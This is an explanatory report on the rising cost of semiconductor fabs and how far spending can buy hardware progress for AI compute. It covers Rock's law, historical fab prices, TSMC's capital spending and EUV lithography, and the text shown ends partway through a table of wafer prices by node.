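# The rising cost of chip factories and how far money can buy hardware progress

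## What a chip factory does and what money can buy in hardware

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon. Fabs are among the most expensive things companies build. A leading fab cost millions of dollars in the 1960s and costs tens of billions today. Rock's law, also called Moore's second law, is the observation that the cost of a new fab doubles about every four years. The original Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors (the electronic switches that do the computing) on a chip doubles about every two years.

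The cost of fabs now directly affects artificial intelligence, because AI companies want more chips than they can get. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, according to Epoch AI's overview *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). TSMC's capital expenditure (spending on buildings and equipment that last for years) was $40.9 billion in 2025, according to its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Its revenue was $122 billion, so its capital intensity (capital expenditure as a share of revenue) was about a third. Six months later, in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC raised its 2026 budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion. This spending might produce better chips, more chips, or only the same chips at a higher price, and the growth of the computing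 available to AI ("compute") depends on which.

### From wafer to chip

A fab starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across, and builds many chips on it at once in layers. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to *How microchips are made*, a guide by ASML, the Dutch company that supplies the most advanced chipmaking machines.

Each layer goes through a similar cycle, described in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023). Machines deposit a thin film on the wafer and cover it with photoresist, a coating that reacts to light. A lithography machine then projects ultraviolet light onto the coating, using a mask that carries the layer's pattern. In the most common kind of resist, the light makes the exposed parts soluble, and a developer washes them away, leaving gaps. Gases or chemical baths etch the film through those gaps, and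 the fab strips off the remaining resist and starts on the next layer. At some stages the fab also bombards the silicon with ions to change how well it conducts electricity, which is necessary for making transistors. The transistors are in the lowest layers, and the metal wiring that connects them is in the layers above.

Grunewald and Phenicie point out in *How AI Chips Are Made* that every step treats the whole wafer, so a fab forms trillions of transistors together. Each transistor therefore becomes cheaper if a finer pattern fits twice as many on a wafer and the extra steps and more expensive machines less than double the cost of processing that wafer. The finest patterns need an EUV machine, a lithography tool that uses extreme-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). ASML is the only company that makes these machines for commercial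 use. Fabs print the coarser layers with older deep-ultraviolet equipment.

Estimates of the number of steps vary with what counts as a step. ASML's guide gives "hundreds"; Li, writing for the same company, gives "thousands"; and EMSNow, an electronics trade site, gives up to 1,400 for the wafer alone. Estimates of the time vary less. A wafer spends about 12 weeks in the fab on average, by EMSNow's figures, and a finished chip can take up to 26 weeks to reach the customer.

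All this happens in a clean room, since a single speck of dust can ruin a chip. The usual standard allows at most ten particles of 100 to 200 nanometres in a cubic metre of air, compared with about 10,000 dust particles in a modern hospital. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes a typical plant run by the American chipmaker, with 1,200 production tools on one floor, each costing millions of dollars. Fans sit above the tools, and two floors below hold pumps, pipes, chillers and electrical gear. Intel says such a plant costs about $10 billion and takes three to five years to build. Most of a plant's cost is for what goes inside the building, which accounts for only 20% to 30% of the total, according to Quartz (2026).

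Some chips on every wafer are defective, and the share that work is called the yield. Yield matters as much to cost as the price of any machine. A fab spends the same on a wafer whether 90% of its chips work or 45%, so each working chip costs twice as much at 45%. A wafer can hold thousands of small chips or only a few dozen large ones, such as AI processors. When the chips are large, a speck that ruins one destroys more of the wafer's value. Engineers raise the yield of a new process over months and years of adjustment, which gives the owner more working chips from the same fab.

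### Nodes, foundries and the parts of an AI chip

The industry calls each generation of manufacturing technology a process node and gives it a name such as "5 nm", "3 nm" or "2 nm". The names once referred to a length on the chip, but nothing on a 2 nm chip now has to measure two nanometres. The newest nodes in volume production are called the leading edge. TSMC's newest is 2 nm, or N2, which entered high-volume manufacturing in the last quarter of 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, it brought in 8% of the company's wafer revenue, against 33% for 3 nm (黃, 2026, *台積電財報*).

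TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, owns no chip factories and sends its designs to TSMC. Intel and Samsung both design and manufacture chips.

Epoch AI lists three inputs that AI chips such as Nvidia's H100 and B200 require. The first is the logic die, the piece of leading-edge silicon that does the arithmetic. The second is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic die and come almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The third is advanced packaging, which joins the logic die and memory into one unit. TSMC's version is called CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. A shortage of any of the three inputs delays the finished product.

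Electricity limits how many AI chips a site can run, so people in the field often measure compute in gigawatts. A gigawatt of AI chips is as many as a data centre drawing one gigawatt can run. Epoch AI uses a round figure of about 1,000 watts per chip, and because cooling and other equipment also draw power, that comes to somewhat fewer than a million chips.

### Three things to pay for

One way to buy hardware progress is to fund research into a better manufacturing process. For example, TSMC expects chips made on its next process, A14, to run 10% to 15% faster than N2 chips at the same power and to fit close to 20% more circuitry into the same area. Research productivity, the usual measure of how well this spending works, is the rate of technical improvement divided by the research effort that produced it.

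The buyer can instead pay for more fabs of an existing kind. In July 2026 TSMC was adding three for 3 nm chips, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. These let the company make more of the chips it could already make.

TSMC reports spending far more on building than on research. Over the five years to 2025, its capital expenditure was $167 billion and its research and development spending was $30 billion. That comparison understates research somewhat, because ASML and other toolmakers do a great deal of their own and recover the cost in the price of their machines, which TSMC counts as capital expenditure. The two kinds of spending also depend on each other, because a better process has no commercial value until somebody builds or converts a fab to run it.

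The remaining option is to buy a larger share of the chips that existing fabs already make. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took only about 12% of the world's advanced logic production in 2025. Makers of phones, personal computers and networking equipment used most of the rest, and Epoch AI observes that AI designers could expand their share by outbidding them. This would shift compute from phones to AI, but the world's total computing would stay about the same because the fabs would process no extra wafers. There is little room to do this with HBM and CoWoS. The same four firms already took more than 90% of both, so a higher bid largely moves parts from one AI company to another. The extra payment becomes profit for the seller, and it adds to the world's computing only if the seller spends it on research or fabs.

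### Spending times price-performance

A simple identity connects budgets to compute:

compute bought = spending × price-performance

Price-performance is the number of computing operations per second that a buyer gets per dollar of hardware. Epoch AI has estimated both terms for the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It measures computing in bit-operations, which weight each operation by the length of the numbers involved, so a chip doesn't score higher just for using shorter numbers. The last row of the table is the product of the two rows above it.

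| | First quarter of 2023 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending, in 2025 dollars | $3.8 billion | $60.1 billion | 16-fold |
| Bit-operations per second per dollar | 5.6 × 10¹¹ | 1.4 × 10¹² | 2.5-fold |
| Bit-operations per second bought | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 8.4 × 10²² | 40-fold |

A 40-fold rise is a little over five doublings, and four of those came from higher spending, even though price-performance improved quickly by historical standards over this period. Price-performance doubled every 1.7 years on Epoch AI's fitted trend, compared with about every 2.5 years across chip generations since the early 2010s.

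The identity is true by definition, but it doesn't mean that doubling the budget doubles the compute. Suppose the industry can make a million AI chips this year and sells them at $30,000 each, for a total of $30 billion. If buyers spend $60 billion instead and the fabs can't make more chips, the price rises to $60,000. Spending has doubled, but price-performance has halved, and buyers get the same million chips. Price-performance can also change for reasons unrelated to technology. In constant dollars, the H100 offered a quarter more performance per dollar in 2025 than in early 2023 because Nvidia's customers were paying less for the same chip.

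What, then, does a dearer fab do to the price of chips? Its cost reaches the buyer only after division by everything the fab makes:

fab cost per working chip = cost of the fab ÷ (wafers over its life × chips per wafer × yield)

Take round numbers, chosen for illustration. A $20 billion fab that processes 50,000 wafers a month for five years handles three million wafers, at about $6,700 of fab cost each. With 40 working processors on a wafer, each carries some $170 of the cost of the fab, leaving out interest. Doubling the price of the fab would add another $170 to a product that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Real AI chips fit this pattern. Logic dies make up only 13% to 14% of what AI chip designers spend on components, Epoch AI estimates, while memory had reached 63% by the end of 2025. (Memory comes from fabs too, so the cost of those counts as well.)

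A more expensive chip does not necessarily make computing more expensive. Nvidia's 2022 H100 cost six times as much as its 2016 P100 but performed seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Moore's law and Rock's law are compatible in the same way. At the stated rates, the price of a fab doubles over four years while the number of transistors on a chip quadruples. If the new fab makes as many chips as the old one, the fab cost per transistor halves. That cost rises instead if density growth slows enough while fab prices keep climbing.

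### When the next dollar buys less, and when it buys nothing yet

Returns diminish when each further unit of an input adds less output than the unit before. In January 2026, TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that the capital expenditure needed for each thousand wafers of monthly capacity is substantially higher for N2 than for N3, and will be higher again for A14. A dollar spent on construction therefore buys less wafer capacity at each new node. It may still buy as much computing, because a wafer at the newer node carries more and faster transistors. But A14 offers only the modest gains given above, and if the cost per wafer rises well beyond them, returns will diminish in computing as well as in wafers.

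Developing a node such as A14, building capacity for it and bringing it to high volume now takes five to seven years, according to TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, who added, "There are no shortcuts." *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (techsoda, 2026) quotes the company as saying that a fab for an existing process takes two to three years to build, and SemiWiki quotes Wei as saying that it takes another one to two years to reach full output. *台積電法說會* (張, 2026), an account of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, reports that a 3 nm fab the company announced that month should begin volume production in the first half of 2028.

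Forecasts depend on whether extra spending meets diminishing returns or delay. With diminishing returns alone, a buyer who doubles the budget might get 50% more chips immediately. With delay, the buyer gets no extra chips for two or three years, then may get twice as many. Until then, the added money mostly goes toward bidding for chips already in production. The industry was in roughly this position in June 2026, when Wei told reporters that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

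Chipmakers can shorten the wait a little. TSMC has brought forward the opening of its second Arizona fab, is getting more wafers from its existing plants, and is converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm work, which reduces its 5 nm capacity. These measures help, but none of them replaces a new fab.

Several kinds of evidence help show how far money can buy hardware progress. The prices of past fabs show how fast the cost of entry has risen, but measuring what the owners got for their money requires the cost of a transistor and of a unit of computing. Economists have measured how much more research effort each improvement now requires. The record of firms and governments that have tried to buy a place at the leading edge is the best test of whether money is enough for a newcomer. For the next few years, the practical question is how quickly spending can become AI chips, which we can estimate from counts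 of EUV machines, memory and packaging capacity. For the longer run, growth models address where the limits on AI compute lie if spending keeps rising, and whether AI that speeds up chip research could loosen them.

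## Cost records: how the price of a fab has grown

### Who stated Rock's law, and about what

The financier Arthur Rock raised the money to start Intel in 1968 and became its first chairman. The Computer History Museum quotes his law as "the cost of capital equipment to build semiconductors will double every four years." That wording covers the machines in a fab but not the building. *5 Commandments* (Ross 2003), a survey of engineers' rules of thumb, applies the four-year doubling to "semiconductor tools". The IET, a British engineering institution, applies it to the cost of fitting out a fab, and the economics blog Conversable Economist applies it to the cost of building the whole plant.

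The accounts also disagree about the date. Conversable Economist dates the law to about the time of Gordon Moore's 1965 article and says that Moore credited it to Rock as a member of Intel's board, but Intel didn't exist in 1965. The IET describes Rock comparing prices in the late 1990s. The law carried his name by October 2002, when he commented on it in an oral history, Rock and Brock's *Arthur Rock* (2002). Rock probably first stated it between Intel's founding and the 1990s, and the museum's quotation is the best evidence that he meant equipment.

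For most purposes, it makes little difference whether a cost figure covers the whole plant or only the equipment inside it. The building is the smaller part of the cost, so the price of a plant can't move far from the price of everything inside it. It matters more whether "tools" means all the machines in a fab or a single one, because the cost of a fab also depends on how many machines it needs and can rise at quite a different rate from the price of each machine.

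Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, reported that when Intel set up its first production line in 1968, a piece of equipment cost about $12,000, whether it was a furnace or a lithography machine. He expected a production lithography tool to cost $12 million within a couple of years. This thousandfold rise over about 29 years means the price doubled every 2.9 years, faster than Rock's law. The new tools processed no more wafers per hour than the old ones, but each wafer had sixteen times the area, so the price of a tool per unit of silicon processed rose about 60-fold, doubling every 4.9 years.

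(The IET gives the same two numbers, $12,000 and $12 million, as the cost of equipping an entire fab. That can't be right, because by the late 1990s Intel was paying more than $2 billion for a plant.)

Moore put the cost of a whole factory then under construction, one that would start 5,000 wafers a week (about 22,000 a month), at more than $2 billion. He expected work on the first $3 billion plant to begin no later than 1998. He was worried because capital costs were rising far faster than the industry's revenue, and he saw little room left to make up the difference by improving yields or keeping machines busier. Revenue couldn't simply grow faster either, since even on its existing trend the industry would account for a tenth of world output by about 2025. He concluded that "the rate of technological progress is going to be controlled from financial realities."

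Two years later, in September 1997, he was calmer. He told Gibbs in the interview *Gordon E. Moore* that the cost of a fab "hasn't proven to be the barrier people thought it would". People had once feared that only a couple of companies could afford a billion-dollar factory, but now, he said, "we all build them". Intel had put $2.7 billion into a plant in Albuquerque, and another near Phoenix would cost more than $2.5 billion once filled. "It's absurd!" Moore said, but he saw no shortage of capital. Intel's margins were holding up, however, and many weaker firms later left the leading edge.

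### What one fab has cost

The longest run of prices comes from an unsigned online book, The Fab's *The Globalized Industry*, which lists a cost for each process node from 2002 to 2025. The Fab also has rougher figures for earlier decades. It is a secondary compilation, and its numbers are best treated as approximate. TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026) puts the 2026 cost of building and equipping a 2 nm fab at $25 billion to $35 billion, but doesn't name a source. The firmest figure for the 1960s is Moore's $12,000 per machine, which is consistent with a plant costing millions.

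| Year | Process node or plant | Cost of one fab | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 1970s | Not given | About $4 million | The Fab |
| 1980 | Not given | About $200 million | The Fab |
| Early 1990s | Not given | $1 billion | The Fab |
| 1995 | 250 nm, about 22,000 wafers a month | Over $2 billion | Moore |
| 1997 | Intel, Albuquerque | $2.7 billion | Gibbs |
| 2002 | 130 nm | $2.0 billion | The Fab |
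| 2004 | 90 nm | $2.5 billion | The Fab |
| 2006 | 65 nm | $3.0 billion | The Fab |
| 2008 | 45/40 nm | $3.5 billion | The Fab |
| 2011 | 28 nm | $5.0 billion | The Fab |
| 2014 | 16/14 nm | $8.0 billion | The Fab |
| 2018 | 7 nm | $11 billion | The Fab |
| 2020 | 5 nm | $15 billion | The Fab |
| 2022 | 3 nm | $20 billion | The Fab |
| 2025 | 2 nm | $28 billion | The Fab |
| 2026 | 2 nm | $25–35 billion | TechSpot |

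The price of a fab rose 7,000-fold between about 1971 and 2025, from $4 million to $28 billion. That is nearly 13 doublings in 54 years, or one every 4.2 years on average, close to the four years of Rock's law. Most of the doublings came early, however. The price had already passed $2 billion by 1995, after nine doublings in 24 years, and the next 30 years brought fewer than four more, so the long-run average is a poor guide to the last three decades. The price hardly rose around the turn of the century: Moore's plant of 1995 and The Fab's 130 nm plant of 2002 both cost about $2 billion. Growth has since picked up, with the price doubling about every five years between 2018 and 2025.

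These figures are also not adjusted for inflation. US consumer prices rose roughly eightfold between 1971 and 2025, so adjusting for inflation reduces the 7,000-fold rise to about 900-fold and lengthens the doubling time to five and a half years. For the period since 2002, the same adjustment lengthens the doubling time from six years to nearly eight.

Differences in fab size are a harder problem. A company can spend twice as much on a fab because each machine costs more or because it wants twice as many wafers, and only the first makes the technology more expensive. Moore's price is the only one in the table that comes with a capacity. His plant cost about $90 million for each thousand wafers of monthly output. Those were eight-inch wafers, and today's have 2.25 times the area, so the comparable figure is a little over $200 million. If the $28 billion fab of 2025 starts 50,000 wafers a month,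 it costs $560 million per thousand, less than three times the adjusted 1995 figure. If it starts only 25,000, it costs $1.1 billion per thousand, more than five times as much as in 1995. TSMC has said publicly only that the cost per unit of capacity at its own fabs rises with each node.

### The $14 billion plant of 2015

A common starting point for testing Rock's law is a price of $14 billion in 2015. Eleven years at one doubling every four years gives:

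$14 billion × 2^(11/4) ≈ $94 billion

No single fab in 2026 costs close to the predicted amount. TechSpot puts the price at $25 billion to $35 billion, about a third of the prediction. That range implies the price has doubled only every 8 to 13 years since 2015.

The $14 billion was the price of a single Samsung fab in Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's New $14 Billion Chip Plant To Manufacture DRAM, Processors In 2017* gave the figure as $14.3 billion. Samsung's *MOU to Construct New Semiconductor Fabrication Plant* (2014), a stock-exchange filing, describes one plant on 790,000 square metres and puts the investment at 15.6 trillion won, "including construction and the equipment". The surrounding industrial complex covers 2.83 million square metres, according to The Korea Times (2014), so the plant took up little more than a quarter of the site. CDRinfo's *Samsung To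 Build Biggest Chip Plant In South Korea* (2015) also attributes the investment to the first manufacturing line, and DW's *Samsung builds mega chip plant* (2015) called it Samsung's largest ever in a single factory.

Still, the Samsung plant is a bad baseline, because growth measured from a record price will look slow. Johnson (2015), in *Samsung Breaks Ground on $14 Billion Fab*, described it as the most expensive chip plant in the world. ETNews compared it with an earlier Samsung line at Hwaseong that had cost 12 trillion won, so Samsung's plants were already large. *The Fab* gives a price of $8 billion for an ordinary 16/14 nm fab in 2014. Rock's law would have raised that to about $54 billion by 2025, when a 2 nm fab cost $28 billion. The law's prediction is therefore still too high, by a factor of about two instead of the three found with the Samsung baseline.

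The plant was also a different kind of fab from those it is usually compared with. Johnson expected it to make 10 nm logic chips. Samsung's filing had not specified the product, and when the line began mass production in July 2017, it made flash memory. Samsung (2017) called it the largest single fab in the industry and planned to bring total investment in the line to 30 trillion won by 2021. At the 2015 exchange rate that is about $27.5 billion, almost twice the well-known $14 billion figure and close to the price of a 2 nm fab today. Owners often equip a fab in stages, and an announced price may cover only the first, so the cost of Pyeongtaek's first line depends on which stages are counted.

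### Where the money goes

If the building takes 20% to 30% of a $28 billion fab, it costs about $6 billion to $8 billion, leaving $20 billion or more for the contents. The split is a little imprecise because an accountant could count the clean room's fans, pumps and chillers as either building or contents. Company accounts give only a partial check on this split. In November 2026 TSMC's board approved $40.9 billion of capital spending, 48% of it for advanced-process equipment, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC's 2026 Capital Approvals Reach About $146.6 Billion* (2026). But that package covers the whole company, and a firm starting many sites at once pays for land and buildings before it pays for tools.

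TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in January 2026 that the cost of new nodes is rising because TSMC's tools are getting more expensive and its processes more complex. Greater complexity raises the cost of a fab even if machine prices stay the same, because a wafer that needs more steps occupies more machines.

Lithography shows how. The IET says that a scanner (a lithography machine) prints one layer on one wafer every 30 seconds or so. Running without a break for a 30-day month, it would print about 86,000 layers. If a process uses the scanner for 20 layers, one machine can serve about 4,300 wafers a month. With 25 layers it can serve only about 3,500, so the fab needs a quarter more scanners for the same output. It needs more of the other tools too, since every added layer also goes through deposition, etching and inspection. (The layer counts are for illustration, and real machines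 stop for maintenance.)

### How an EUV machine works and what it costs

The smallest feature a lithography machine can print depends on the wavelength of its light and on its optics:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k₁ is a factor that reflects the difficulty of the process. Engineers can lower k₁ to about 0.3 without extreme effort. At that value, the best deep-ultraviolet machines, which use 193 nm light and an aperture of 1.35, can make features of about 43 nm. An EUV machine with 13.5 nm light and an aperture of 0.33 reaches about 12 nm. The newest EUV machines, known as High-NA, have an aperture of 0.55 and reach about 7 nm.

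Light of this wavelength is hard to make and handle. A generator fires tens of thousands of tiny drops of molten tin per second through a vacuum. A laser first flattens each drop, then turns it into a plasma hot enough to give off EUV light. Air and glass both absorb this light, so its whole path has to be in a vacuum, and the machine steers it with mirrors instead of lenses. The mask is a mirror too. Each mirror has dozens of very thin layers and reflects only about 70% of the light that reaches it, so less than 3% remains after ten reflections, which is one reason the source has to be so powerful. The last mirrors shrink the mask's pattern and focus it on the resist, while a stage moves the wafer underneath with nanometre precision.

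A fab without EUV can still print fine patterns by splitting one layer across several masks, then exposing and etching the wafer once for each mask. Every extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of error. An EUV machine can often print the same layer in one pass, so it may lower the cost of a wafer despite the machine's price.

EUV scanners have cost more than expected. *Moore's Law thrives* (Laser Focus World, 2003) reported an expected price of $50 million, which some people already saw as a sign that chip scaling was ending. Early production machines cost about $150 million. The IET puts the price at about $200 million for a current scanner and more than $350 million for the next generation. It says that a fab needs ten, along with cheaper scanners of the older type. Ten would cost $2 billion at the lower price and $3.5 billion at the higher one, or 7% to 13% of a $28 billion fab.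 EUV scanners are the most expensive single machines in a fab, but most of the tool budget goes to the hundreds of other machines.

### TSMC's spending and its revenue

Company accounts avoid some of the problems with fab prices because they record money a firm has actually spent. In October 2026, TSMC raised its 2026 sales growth forecast to 44% and left its capital budget for the year unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). The table shows capital intensity calculated from TSMC's accounts and forecasts. The 2024 revenue is calculated from the 35.9% growth that TSMC reported for 2025.

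| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital expenditure | $29.8 billion | $40.9 billion | $60–64 billion |
| Revenue | About $90 billion | $122 billion | About $176 billion |
| Capital intensity | 33% | 34% | 34–36% |

TSMC's capital spending doubles in two years, but its capital intensity (capital spending as a share of revenue) hardly changes because revenue nearly doubles too. Conversable Economist, summarising a 2025 paper by Albrecht, Manne, Teece and Zúñiga, gives 30% to 50% as TSMC's typical capital intensity, so the largest budget in the company's history is near the bottom of that range. Moore feared in 1995 that costs would outgrow revenue, but TSMC's revenue has kept pace.

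It may not always do so. TSMC has to commit the money years before it sells the chips, and it can't return a fab if demand falls. If revenue had stayed at its 2025 level, the 2026 budget would have taken half of it. C.C. Wei, the chairman, is aware that his customers may be asking for too much. In July 2026 he said that each of them tells him the truth about its needs, but "all the truth together is not a truth", and that TSMC checks the progress of AI data centres to make sure its chips won't sit in storage. He still expected demand to stay very strong until 2029 or 2030. Huang declined to give a budget for the next three years, saying only that it would be far above the $101 billion of the previous three. The 2026 budget alone is about 60% of that sum.

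TSMC assigns 70% to 80% of its 2026 budget, or $42 billion to $51 billion, to advanced processes. About 10% goes to specialty technologies, and the remaining 10% to 20% to advanced packaging, testing, mask making and other items.

By EconoTimes' count, the four capital packages that TSMC's board approved in 2026 total $146.6 billion, more than twice what the company plans to spend that year. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC approves US$29.44 billion capital budget for expansion* (2026) reported the August package of $29.4 billion. The approvals authorise projects that TSMC pays for later, so adding them to annual capital expenditure would count the same fabs twice.

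### Arizona

TSMC's Arizona programme has the largest announced total. In July 2026 the company added $100 billion to its plans there, bringing them to $265 billion. The new money is for fabs at 2 nm and below and for advanced packaging plants. Wei said it would probably pay for "four or more" facilities and confirmed that this count includes packaging. TechSpot's headline of at least four more 2 nm fabs is therefore an overstatement, though its article says the campus could eventually have ten fabs and two packaging plants.

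These numbers give a rough check on the price of a fab. Four or more plants for $100 billion average at most $25 billion each, and twelve facilities for $265 billion average about $22 billion each. Both averages mix fabs with packaging plants and older nodes with newer ones, but they still make a price near $94 billion seem unlikely.

The $265 billion has no timetable. Wei said TSMC has a plan, but the schedule depends on the market and on customers. TSMC announced the Arizona project in May 2020, and the first fab entered high-volume production in the last quarter of 2024. Builders had finished the second fab by January 2026, but most of the spending on it was still to come. TSMC expected to install its tools that year and begin high-volume production in the second half of 2027. By January, TSMC had also started building a third fab and was applying for permits for a fourth and for the first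 packaging plant. It is also building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan over the same years.

Making chips in Arizona costs more than making them in Taiwan, but TSMC's earnings calls express the difference only through its profit margin, and only for all its overseas fabs together, including those in Japan and Germany. It expects them to lower its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points in the early years and by 3 to 4 points later. How large a cost gap this implies depends on how much of its revenue comes from overseas:

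fall in company margin = overseas share of revenue × gap between home and overseas margins

If overseas fabs brought in 10% of revenue, a 3-point fall in TSMC's overall margin would mean their margins were 30 points lower than those of its fabs at home. At 20% of revenue, the gap would be 15 points. Part of this gap comes from starting up new plants and would shrink as output grew. TSMC expected the rapid start of 2 nm production to take 3 to 4 points off its margin in the second half of 2026, about as much as the whole overseas programme at its later stage. The company can absorb both for now because its gross margin was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026.

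## Cost per transistor and per unit of computing

A fab that costs more can still make cheaper computing if its chips improve faster than its price rises. The comparison starts with the cost of making one working chip:

cost per working chip = wafer cost ÷ (chips per wafer × yield) + packaging and testing

The cost of a wafer covers silicon, chemicals, labour, electricity and maintenance, plus a share of the fab's price. The $20 billion fab discussed earlier can make 50,000 wafers a month. If its owner writes it off over five years, the capital cost per wafer is about $6,700 at full output and about $9,500 at 70% use, because the same cost is spread over fewer wafers. Over ten years at full output, the average falls to about $3,300.

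Suppose the next fab costs 1.4 times as much, or $28 billion, for the same number of wafers. (Rock's law gives this ratio if a new node arrives every two years.) At full output over five years, the capital cost is about $9,300 per wafer. With yield unchanged, transistor density has to rise by more than 1.4 times for the capital cost per transistor to fall. A traditional node doubled the density, so the capital cost per transistor fell to 0.7 of its old level (1.4 ÷ 2). If density rises only 1.2 times, the capital cost per transistor rises by about 17% (1.4 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.17).

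The 1.4 figure is close to recent experience. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at TSMC's 5 nm node (N5) and costs $28 billion to $30 billion at N2. The 3 nm node came between them, so the cost rose by an average of about a third per node. It rose partly because TSMC can reuse fewer of its old machines. At the last major transition, 60% to 70% of the equipment carried over, but the newest nodes use a different transistor structure, and A16, a 1.6 nm process that follows N2, also moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer.

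Idle capacity can raise a fab's costs more than its location does. TSMC spends less than 10% more to process a wafer in Arizona than in Taiwan, according to the engineering cost model in TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*. At TSMC's gross margin of 67.7%, a 10% higher cost would lower the margin on those wafers by only about 3 points. If the gap between TSMC's home and overseas margins is 15 to 30 points, most of it must come from something else, such as new plants that are not yet full or the older, cheaper chips TSMC makes in Japan.

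### How transistors got cheaper

For decades density rose much faster than the cost of a wafer. The economist Kenneth Flamm uses a simple identity to separate the two, set out by Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore’s Law*:

cost per transistor = processing cost per area of good silicon × area per transistor

Until the mid-1990s, a new node arrived about every three years and halved the area of a transistor. The processing cost per area hardly rose over the long run, because chipmakers periodically moved to larger wafers, which are cheaper to process per square centimetre. The cost per transistor therefore roughly halved every three years, a fall of about 21% a year. When nodes began arriving every two years, it fell by almost 30% a year.

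The industry last moved to a larger wafer, 300 mm across, around 2002. It expected to adopt 450 mm wafers at the 22 nm node but never did, and wafer costs have climbed since, with no larger wafer to offset the rise. Flamm read the following figures off a chart that Intel showed investors in 2015, in which the 130 nm node equals 1.

| Year | Node | Wafer cost per area | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
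| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2002 | 130 nm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2004 | 90 nm | 1.09 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 2006 | 65 nm | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 2008 | 45 nm | 1.43 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 2010 | 32 nm | 1.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 2012 | 22 nm | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 2014 | 14 nm | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

On these numbers, the cost of a square centimetre of processed silicon grew by a factor of 2.5 in twelve years, but the cost of a transistor still fell 89%, or about 17% a year.

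Intel's 2012 chart had shown transistor costs falling about 30% a year in the mid-2000s, with the decline then slowing to 18%. The 2015 chart revised the earlier declines to between 12% and 18% a year, which made progress seem to be speeding up. Flamm thinks Intel had probably stopped counting the transistors on real chips and started using a theoretical density, which leaves out the extra space that wiring needs.

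Delays also slow the fall in cost per transistor. Intel expected its 10 nm node to arrive three years after 14 nm and cut the cost of a transistor by 41%, or about 16% a year. The node took more than five years, so even if the 41% was right, the cost fell by only about 10% a year.

### Whether the fall stopped at 28 nm

In March 2014 MonolithIC 3D, a company that develops three-dimensional chips, announced on its blog that Moore's law had stopped at 28 nm. *Moore's Law did indeed stop at 28nm* (Sekar 2016) repeats the original claim that the industry could still double the transistors in a device, "but not at lower cost". Or-Bach, the company's chief executive, reports that Milind Shah of Google confirmed this at an industry conference in 2023. Shah said that transistor cost used to fall to 0.7 times its previous level at each node, but that this had "stalled at 28 nm" and the cost had stayed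 flat since. *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, in Tom's Hardware, instead describes Shah's finding as a rise since 2012 in the cost of 100 million gates (a gate is a small circuit of a few transistors). If Shah's figures were in current dollars, a flat cost would still mean a fall of about a quarter after inflation, which is very little over eleven years.

Or-Bach's company has an interest in the claim because it promotes stacking as the alternative to finer nodes, but people with other interests were saying much the same. Flamm lists Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom among the chip designers who complained publicly that their costs had stopped falling as they used to. Samsung's director of foundry marketing, who had every reason to recommend the company's newest process, said that cost per transistor had increased at 14 nm. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20 nm generation and kept making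 graphics chips at 28 nm for five years. Vaidyanathan's doctoral thesis, *Exploiting Challenges of Sub-20 nm CMOS for Affordable Technology Scaling* (2014), reproduces an Nvidia chart that projected a steep rise in wafer prices below 20 nm and an IBM chart with cost per gate rising below 22 nm.

The main reply is that the trend in cost per transistor depends on how many chips the designer sells. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, published a graph in which the cost of a transistor falls much more steeply at 100 million units than at 300,000. The difference comes from fixed costs. By Flamm's figures, a set of masks cost $450,000 to $700,000 at the 130 nm node and $10 million to $18 million at 14 nm. Designing an advanced chip cost under $30 million in 2004 and $270 million in 2014. A $14 million mask set adds $2,800 to the cost of each wafer in an order of 5,000, but only $140 in an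 order of 100,000. Flamm argues that this could explain why Intel, which sold 100 million processors in a single quarter of 2014, reported falling costs while foundry customers reported stagnant ones.

Mask and design costs are small relative to the price of an AI processor. Making a million processors at 40 working chips per wafer takes 25,000 wafers. Even at that modest volume, the 14 nm mask set costs $14 per processor and the design costs $270, while each processor sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

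Volume, however, can't offset a rise in the cost of the wafer itself. TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices, so outsiders must estimate them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, modelled them for 2020. For later nodes there are press reports, collected in HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes*, and by the market research firm TrendForce.

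| Node | Price of a 300 mm wafer | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nodes of about 2015 | Under $5,000 | HWCooling |
| 7 nm | $9,346 | CSET |
| 5 nm | $16,988 | CSET |
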